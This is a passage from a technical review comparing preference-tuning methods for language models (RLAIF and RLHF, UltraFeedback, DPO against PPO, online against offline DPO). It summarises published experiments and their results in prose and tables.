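| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a same-size labeller preferred to SFT | 68% | – |
| Direct-RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |
| Direct-RLAIF preferred to RLAIF with a same-size labeller | 60% | – |

The small differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the first three rows are not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, where many answers were equally safe, evaluators rated each answer separately. They judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the SFT model's. RLAIF's lead over the other two was statistically significant.

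Longer summaries explain part of the improvement over SFT. Summaries averaged 164 characters with RLAIF, 161 with RLHF and 132 with SFT. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, RLAIF's win rate over SFT fell from 71% to 59% and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. Most of the advantage over SFT disappears, but RLAIF and RLHF remain about equal, with RLAIF winning 47% of the comparisons between them. The correction made little difference for helpful dialogue.

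Human labels produced more accurate reward models, but the resulting policies were equally good. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred answer 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. One possible reason the extra accuracy didn't produce better policies is that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits. Another result also suggests that reward model accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. Labels from the plain prompt gave a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning gave one with 74.2%, but evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second reward model 59% of the time.

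In the main experiment, the labeller was far larger than the model it helped to train. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation task with PaLM 2 XS, a labeller no larger than the policy. It agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% for the large labeller. A likely reason is that the small model often chose a summary because of its position. Averaging over both orders turns many of those choices into labels near 0.5, which have little effect on the reward model.

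**Direct-RLAIF** leaves out the reward model. Instead, the labelling model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score before rescaling is 7.1. An ordinary reward model is trained on answers from the initial policy and becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas a general-purpose labelling model was not trained on those answers. However, the labelling model has to run throughout training. With PaLM 2 XS as the labelling model for both methods, evaluators preferred direct-RLAIF to ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length.

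Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone. For summarisation, a policy trained with a reward model that used both kinds of label beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues tested only one way of combining the labels. They suggest that others might work, such as running RLAIF first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

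Nothing in the procedure is specific to PaLM 2, so the main finding probably carries over to open-weight assistants for other short texts whose quality an ordinary reader can see. It is much weaker evidence about code, mathematics or specialist questions, where a judge may have to solve the problem to know which answer is right. It is also weak evidence about larger policies, because every policy tested started from the same small closed model. Even among everyday tasks there was an exception, a fourth dataset called Stanford Human Preferences, on which neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement over SFT after the correction for length.

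### UltraFeedback and open models

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) brought AI feedback to general-purpose open models. They collected 63,967 prompts from six datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written standard for each score, showed it all four answers to a prompt together and asked it to give a reason for each score.

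UltraFeedback used GPT-4's scores to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 2, then ran PPO with it on UltraLM, an open chat model of the same size. UltraLM's average win rate on three sets of prompts rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained with human feedback, scored 59.5%, but it had a different pretrained model and different SFT data. GPT-4 also judged these tests, which may favour a policy trained on its preferences.

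Cui and colleagues checked the results by having three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed between 55% and 58% of the time, so by that measure GPT-4 was as good as another annotator.

On the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, GPT-4 gave the PPO model an average win rate of 67.3% and the students gave it 64.3%. But the students' rate was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on one set of prompts and almost 15 points lower on another, and these differences cancelled out in the average. On reasoning questions, an expert worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' judgements, which showed that GPT-4 had marked the trained model down too often.

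UltraFeedback also tested combining AI and human labels. A reward model trained only on its AI-labelled data predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but nearly all of the gain came on those same three datasets. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model learned the preferences of the people who labelled the added datasets, but little that improved its predictions on other data.

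### Does the gain come from a stronger model?

UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, while many SFT datasets of the time contained answers from the weaker GPT-3.5. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that this mismatch explained RLAIF's success in open models. A developer with access to GPT-4 could have trained on its answers instead.

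The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, and several open pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For SFT, a model learned from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. For RLAIF, it learned from answers to 10% of the prompts and then, using DPO, from GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. Each model's score was the share of 805 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer to an older OpenAI model's.

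When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, RLAIF improved some of them by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, without any preference learning, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the preferences, RLAIF gave little or no improvement over SFT alone. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. The result is striking because the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and graded the final answers, which favoured RLAIF.

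Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference learning makes the best of the student's own answers more likely, but hardly any of these are as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher earns a higher average reward. The simulation also shows that feedback should do better than imitation when the student already produces some answers better than the teacher's.

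The pretrained model mattered too. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% when trained on preferences between its own answers and 68.5% when the answers came from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own answers and only 47.6% with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from the reinforcement-learning step come almost entirely from using a weaker model for SFT than for feedback. This conclusion fits the open recipes of 2023 better than AI feedback in general. In Lee and colleagues' helpful-dialogue experiment with direct-RLAIF, the judge was the same model the policy started from, so the policy had no stronger model to learn from. Human evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A fair test of AI feedback against SFT should therefore use the same outside model for both, and the result will depend on how much stronger that model is than the policy.

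Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so their comparisons may contain information that their written answers lack. For a language model, however, comparing two long answers may take more computation than writing one, because the model has to process both.

### Where human labels still help

*RLTHF* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o labels by training models with DPO and measuring how often each beat the SFT model. On Reddit summaries, the win rate was 60.2% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o's, much as in Google's experiment. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini it was 56.4%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, human labels gave 55.7% and GPT-4o's only 49.2%, no better than SFT. Whether AI labels can replace human ones evidently varies even between setups that look similar.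 Lee and colleagues had found no deficit for AI labels on data from the same source, but they trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness and gave the labeller different instructions for each.

In the same experiment, having people label only the 6–7% of the data where human labels were most needed gave a higher win rate than having them label all of it. Adding the same number of human labels at random did not work as well. The targeted method also filtered out noisy pairs that the all-human baseline kept, so the filtering may account for much of its lead.

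Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but systematic errors remain. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will learn that preference very precisely. Human labels also have some bias, as the effect of length on Google's evaluators shows.

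This may explain why pooling human and AI labels can work less well than expected. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI preferences as coming from a different distribution from human ones and corrects the resulting bias. This produced better models than training on a plain mixture of the two kinds of label. Another approach, in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), is to train a small judge on labelled data and use it to label the rest.

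Annotators' preferences depend partly on whether they rate answers separately or compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same answers, and the two disagreed for 60% of pairs, with both human and AI annotators. Datasets like UltraFeedback, which turn ratings into pairs, may therefore contain different preferences than direct comparisons would have produced.

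AI judges are also better at predicting a group's taste than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with individual UltraFeedback students 59.7% of the time, but with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and used them to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this was still too low to replace human evaluation.

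Lambert knows of no study that measures the best balance of human and AI labels for RLHF across a broad range of tasks. He recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. He reports that companies across the industry see human data as a major technical advantage, but they disclose little about their practices, so it is hard to tell how much they base that belief on controlled comparisons.

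### Choosing the judge

Developers who use AI feedback have to choose a judge model and decide what to ask it. One recent approach is to give the judge a rubric, a checklist for a particular prompt. In an example that Lambert quotes, a user asks for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and also includes clear and engaging writing as a criterion. The judge scores each answer against the rubric, and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Rubrics work best where quality can be partly checked, but not by a program.

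The Apertus 1.5 team, which built a fully open family of models in Switzerland, instead simplified the question. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of DPO with different judges. For the offline stage, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored answers on the same four aspects as UltraFeedback. For online DPO, where the judge has to score new answers during training, the team wanted a judge that needed less compute.

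They first checked whether all four aspects were necessary. Across 60,829 prompts with answers from a pool of 30 models, they removed the effects of prompt difficulty and model strength and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.75 between the aspects. They decided to score helpfulness alone. They then compared three judges on benchmarks that measure how often a judge ranks the better answer first:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
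|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.1% | 65.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.0% | 76.5% | 83.3% |

The 27-billion-parameter judge matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter one on all three averages, and it runs on one machine, while the larger judge needs four. Larger labellers agreed with people more often in Google's experiment, but those all came from one generation of models, whereas here the smaller judge is newer. The larger judge is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion parameters per token, so the gap in computation is smaller than the gap in total parameters.

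On RewardBench 2, the 27B model was less accurate than the 235B one on factuality (77.9% against 80.4%), safety (91.8% against 94.7%) and whether an answer keeps to the question (81.4% against 87.5%). Its average made up for these losses mainly through the Ties category (87.1% against 76.0%). A developer might therefore prefer the 235B judge when training a model for safety and the 27B judge when training one for mathematics, where it was ahead on all three benchmarks. However, Xu and colleagues compared the judges only on these benchmarks and did not train a policy with each, and Google's results show that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy.

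## Does DPO match PPO when the data and starting model are the same?

In the best-controlled comparison so far, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across eleven benchmarks, while changing the preference data moved the scores several times as much. Other studies report much wider gaps, some favouring PPO and some DPO. But in those studies, either the methods received different feedback or one of them made its starting model worse.

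### Dialogue, safety and code

By early 2024, the best-known commercial assistants used PPO, while many of the top results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was really better or researchers were running PPO badly.

The dialogue experiment started from Llama 2 7B and used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 human comparisons. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which was not used in training, scored the results. The SFT model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 also compared DPO's and PPO's answers to 100 prompts, rating PPO's better on 42 and DPO's better on 30, with 28 ties. A lead of 12 in 100 could be chance, but human evaluators also preferred PPO's answers, by 45% to 29%.

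The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons labelled for both safety and helpfulness. Starting from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Much of DPO's shortfall came from a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write itself. DPO's rate rose to 71.8% when the starting model was first fine-tuned on safe answers from the dataset. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe answers as well raised it to 95.8%, though the model became much less helpful. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers, labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9%, but PPO's answers were still more helpful.

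Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. The DPO loss is lowest when B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% has the same loss as one that always gives A. A policy trained with PPO cannot give C, because the KL penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite. The example is extreme, because a real language model gives every text some probability. But in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of an answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

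The third test was competitive programming, with Code Llama models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, rather than a score from a learned reward model. An iterative form of DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, with five attempts at each, the 34B model solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. The 7B model did not improve with either method, solving 30.0% after SFT, 29.4% after PPO and 20.9% after DPO. On the harder CodeContest problems, PPO raised the 34B model's score from 15.2% to 22.4%, but ordinary DPO scored zero and produced meaningless fragments of code. This failure shows how easily DPO can fail on such data, but the zero is a poor estimate of what a working DPO run would have scored.

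### The same preference pairs on eleven benchmarks

The code results mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the feedback. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the two more cleanly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the pairs and another with PPO, using the dataset's prompts and a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs.

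The eleven benchmarks fall into six skills. A positive number means that PPO scored higher:

| Skill | Average difference, PPO minus DPO | Datasets on which PPO led |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | 3 of 5 |
| Coding | +2.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safety | +2.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall | +0.7 | 5 of 5 |

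Coding is the only skill in which PPO led on every dataset. PPO's advantage in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. These visitors often seem to have preferred toxic answers, and training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO's safety score was slightly higher on average. PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

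The overall difference between PPO and DPO across the five datasets is statistically significant but close to the size of the noise. Ivison and colleagues report an average score of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison, but 61.7 for the same setup in a later test of batch sizes. PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on that dataset and by only 0.1 on HH-RLHF.

Other changes to the recipe help to put the choice of algorithm in proportion:

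| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback, both with DPO | +3.2 |
| UltraFeedback's single overall score to an average of its four aspect scores, with DPO | +0.7 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | +0.6 |
| More varied training data for the 13B reward model | −0.6 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts for PPO, with the 13B reward model | −0.3 |

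Training with DPO on UltraFeedback therefore worked better than training with PPO on any of the other four datasets. Even a small change in how UltraFeedback's scores were turned into preference pairs mattered as much as the choice between DPO and PPO did on average.

The 70B reward model helped mainly in mathematics, where it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 53% to 58%. When PPO also used prompts from GSM8K's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. DPO cannot learn from a prompt without labelled answers. But PPO's reward model must be able to score answers to the new prompts accurately. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts from other sources gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts.

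As in Google's experiment with AI labels, better reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Training the 13B reward model on a broader data mixture raised its score from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, but the policy's average score fell.

In a smaller test with Llama 3 8B, PPO again scored higher than DPO, although Ivison and colleagues describe DPO as the better method here in their text. The SFT baseline averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, and PPO 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the run with the 70B reward model lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

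Although the two methods had the same labels, PPO needed far more computing time. A 13B DPO run on UltraFeedback took nine hours, while PPO took about ten hours to train the reward model and then three days on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that the comparison is also unequal because a method with a reward model has a source of information that DPO lacks. It recommends comparing any new method that uses a reward model against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and amount of generated text.

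The result can also depend on how researchers divide the preference labels. *TaP* (2025) compared PPO and DPO on twelve SFT models, using half of each preference dataset to train the reward model and the other half to run PPO and DPO. DPO therefore learned only from the labels in the second half, while PPO used only the prompts from that half and relied on a reward model trained on the first. Ivison and colleagues avoided this difference by giving both methods every preference pair.

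### Which settings mattered

PPO has many more settings than DPO, and some of them decide whether it works at all. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiment, a basic version of PPO more than halved the 34B model's score on introductory problems, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes turned this loss into a gain:

- Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard range, brought the score back to 38.1%.
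- A larger batch raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The KL penalty then measures drift from a more recent version of the policy and restrains it less.

In dialogue, the same three changes raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO's 0.611. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) summarises the two 2024 comparisons as showing that PPO can outperform DPO when carefully tuned, a condition that fits the code results better than the dialogue results.

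Ivison and colleagues found that PPO did slightly worse with larger batches. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so they tried generating 512 answers at once instead of 64. This cut a run from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. They still updated the model on 64 answers at a time, so by the last updates in each batch the answers came from an outdated version of the model. Xu and colleagues made their updates larger along with their batches, which probably explains why they saw a benefit.

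The strength of the KL penalty, β, also mattered, and its best value depended on the reward model. With the 13B reward model, lowering β much below 0.05 sharply reduced the overall score, while the 70B one worked well at 0.0325. A low β continued to improve results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, even as mathematics scores fell. This would be expected from optimising too hard against the reward models, because they were trained on GPT-4's preferences.

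Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO about as thoroughly as PPO. In pilot runs on two datasets, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL penalties and various batch sizes and training lengths for PPO. Xu and colleagues tuned the two methods less evenly. For DPO, they tuned the batch size but kept the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶. They tested β separately, but only from 0.05 to 0.2, and the dialogue score varied little, from 0.597 to 0.611. Ivison and colleagues got their best DPO results with a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so some of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured may come from DPO settings that Xu and colleagues didn't try.

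### Training on one domain and testing on another

A model meets requests that its preference data did not cover, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on tasks with a change of domain. They started from two pretrained open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. In the main task, the preference pairs concerned summaries of Reddit posts, and the test included news articles. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on the pairs. GPT-5-nano then judged how often each model's summary was better than a human-written one. The results for Llama were as follows:

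| Method | Reddit, after SFT on Reddit | News, after SFT on Reddit | Reddit, after SFT on both | News, after SFT on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 67.9% | 60.7% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain and that GRPO prevents this. Their evidence is the gap between Reddit and news scores, which after SFT on Reddit is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO. But the two methods score almost the same on news, and DPO's gap is larger because it does much better on Reddit. After SFT on both domains, DPO leads on both. It also leads on Olmo, scoring 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, against 72.5% and 55.9% for GRPO. The claim fits ORPO better. The Llama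 model trained with ORPO only on Reddit data scored 61.0% on Reddit and 35.3% on news, and the news score was no better than SFT's.

On Reddit, PPO lowered the model's score from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3%, even though the model had preference data for that domain. The drop may reflect a problem with the implementation, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute it partly to PPO's known instability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO is easier to run, but weak evidence about how a well-tuned PPO would perform.

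The source of the data again mattered more than the algorithm. In another version, a stronger model wrote summaries of the news articles, and the researchers used these as the chosen answers and the original reference summaries as the rejected ones. Fine-tuning Llama on the stronger model's summaries gave 83.4% on news, the best result of any method. Adding DPO lowered it to 78.5%, and GRPO reached 80.2%. A tenth of this synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

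The methods did not rank consistently on the other two tasks. When models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions, most methods without the stronger model's help scored around 60%. In the safety task, training covered cybercrime and the test also included violence. After fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers, Olmo responded safely 99.8% of the time on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but DPO then reduced these rates to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not cause a comparable drop. Razin and colleagues found a similar fall after DPO in their refusal experiment, so likelihood displacement may also be involved here, although Karouzos and colleagues did not test for it.

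To measure diversity, they had the Llama models write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. The diversity score was one minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), so higher scores mean more varied summaries. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. With the stronger model's data, the offline methods' scores fell to 0.07–0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed the stronger model's template, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. The judge did not penalise this repetition because it was given one summary at a time.

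### Why a reward model might help

All the information a reward model has about human preferences comes from its training pairs, so using it to label new answers adds none. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, the two-stage method should produce the same policy as direct training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove this under ideal conditions in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), then ask why results differ in practice.

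They compared two ways of training Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both used the DPO loss, to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version learned directly from human preference pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. The experiment tests the value of using a reward model to rank fresh answers, not the value of PPO itself.

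Several explanations for the online version's advantage failed. Extra training was not the cause, because both versions took the same number of update steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when every training answer came from the same SFT model, so it did not depend on the reward model learning from more varied data than the policy, as often happens.

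Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, a model can score routes after learning only that good ones reach the exit without passing through a wall. Producing a route requires learning which way to turn at every point, which takes many more examples. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model can learn a simple scoring rule from a limited set of pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies.

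Shi and colleagues reach a similar view by analysing token-by-token generation mathematically. A reward model scores a finished answer, but DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy has to learn how promising each partial answer is, given everything the reference model might write next. This target can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Both groups tested their accounts on small models:

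| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model learns preferences better than DPO's implicit reward does | Swamy and colleagues on Reddit summaries; Shi and colleagues on 1,000 to 9,000 safety and quality pairs | Confirmed in both |
| For summaries, a small reward model is enough | Choosing the best of several summaries with reward models of different sizes | Confirmed |
| The online advantage disappears when answers are very short | Two-word summaries | About 1 point remained |
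| It disappears when scoring is as hard as writing | Reward based on word overlap with a hidden human summary | Confirmed |
| It disappears with enough data | Training on growing fractions of the dataset | Not reached; the gap stayed at 10–12 points |
| RLHF wins when only the policy is too limited | Freezing half of the policy's layers | Confirmed |
| DPO wins when only the reward model is too limited | Training only the last part of the reward model | Confirmed |
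| The online advantage grows on tasks that need long-range planning | None yet | Untested |

Another possible explanation for the word-overlap result is that the reward model was too inaccurate to help because it did not have access to the human summary at test time, which would remove the online advantage under almost any theory.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and ran each experiment three times. Their tests of limited models compared RLHF with online DPO, so they are weaker evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset. For the case with a good reward model, they used the model that defined the true reward, so RLHF had a perfect reward model, which no developer has. When both the reward model and the policy were limited, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model.

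They also use their theory to explain earlier results. They attribute PPO's lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments to a good reward model, and DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak one, based on GPT-2 Large. These explanations are plausible, but nobody measured whether the models in those studies met the theory's conditions. In practice, the reward model and the policy are probably both imperfect, and in that case either method can win under the theory.

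The idea that scoring answers is easier than writing them leads to more specific predictions, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. In its favour, Ivison and colleagues found that outside mathematics a 70B reward model gave hardly better results than a 13B one, as expected if a fairly small model can learn to score answers well. Against it, Karouzos and colleagues also used Reddit summaries, and their DPO models beat GRPO by 27 points in that domain, where GRPO should have won. However, they used a different optimiser for each method, and their PPO run damaged the model, so the practical difficulty of reinforcement learning may have outweighed any advantage from the reward model.

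## How much depends on where the compared answers come from?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that DPO did about as well as GRPO when the model learned from its own recent answers. When all the answers came from the model as it was before training, DPO fell about 4 points behind GRPO on a mathematics test and 16 to 20 points behind on two chat benchmarks. But in Apertus 1.5, online and offline DPO differed by about half a point on average, and the offline version did better at the larger model size. Developers who train on stored answers also have to decide whether each pair needs a good chosen answer or only a clear difference in quality.

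### One procedure with different refresh intervals

Offline and online DPO can run as the same loop. A generating model, which starts as a copy of the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. A program, a reward model or a judge model scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair. The policy takes one step on the DPO loss for a batch of these pairs. Every s steps, the policy's current parameters replace those of the generating model.

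Training is online when s = 1, because every answer comes from the current policy, and offline when the generating model is never replaced. Lanchantin and colleagues call everything in between semi-online. In a run of 1,000 steps with s = 100, for example, ten successive versions of the policy generate the answers, and no answer comes from a version more than 99 steps old. Iterative DPO, an older practice, usually has a longer interval, because the generating model is replaced only after a full pass through the dataset.

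A longer interval between updates to the generating model makes training easier to speed up. In online training, the policy must wait for new answers at every step. In semi-online training, the generating model stays the same for s steps, so other machines can produce and score the answers for all those steps in parallel.

Researchers also use "offline" for datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which other models wrote the answers. A policy trained on its own earlier answers starts with text it would plausibly write, and its outputs become less like that text as training changes the policy. If other models wrote the answers, much of the text may be unlike the policy's own from the start.

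Developers decide separately when to update the reference model. They can keep it frozen for the whole run or refresh it together with the generating model. Refreshing it loosens the KL penalty.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed a fully online version of DPO with an AI judge, called online AI feedback. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the method also works with the IPO loss or another pairwise loss instead of DPO's.

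### Why stored answers fall behind

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much online sampling helps. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and mostly trained policies with 770 million parameters. Instead of human judges, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four existing datasets and later to judge the trained policies.

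The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then compared new answers while the policy trained, so both policies relied on the same preference data. Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that moves further from that model has more opportunity both to improve and to exploit the preference model's errors.

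As the policy moved away from the SFT model, its win rate rose and then fell on all four datasets. The online version reached a higher peak on each, with the largest leads on summaries and helpful dialogue. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain this gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

They then tested several possible causes. One was that the online policy saw a wider range of answers. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Keeping the original order would have repeated the online run exactly, since each step would have used the same data. Training on the shuffled pairs was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but it came close to online training on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena.

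The timing of the answers therefore seems to matter as well as their content. A likely reason is that a policy learns most from mistakes it currently makes. Once it has stopped making an error, another pair that penalises that error helps little, while its new answers contain the errors that remain. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the policy.

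Offline training on better answers did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online policy, which was much stronger than the SFT model, write both answers to each prompt. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. Offline training did improve when the answers were close to what the SFT model would write, and training on such answers resembles the first stage of an online run.

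The offline policies ranked stored pairs more accurately than the online ones, but the online policies wrote better answers. The offline policies' implicit rewards put the preferred answer first 60–70% of the time, compared with about 50% or slightly less for the online policies. Accuracy on the training pairs, which developers can easily monitor during DPO, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the text the model will produce.

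### Refreshing the answers of an 8B model

Tang and colleagues used small, older models and a simulated judge. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied the refresh interval. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For chat, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair.

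The chat scores below use GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rate for answer length, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
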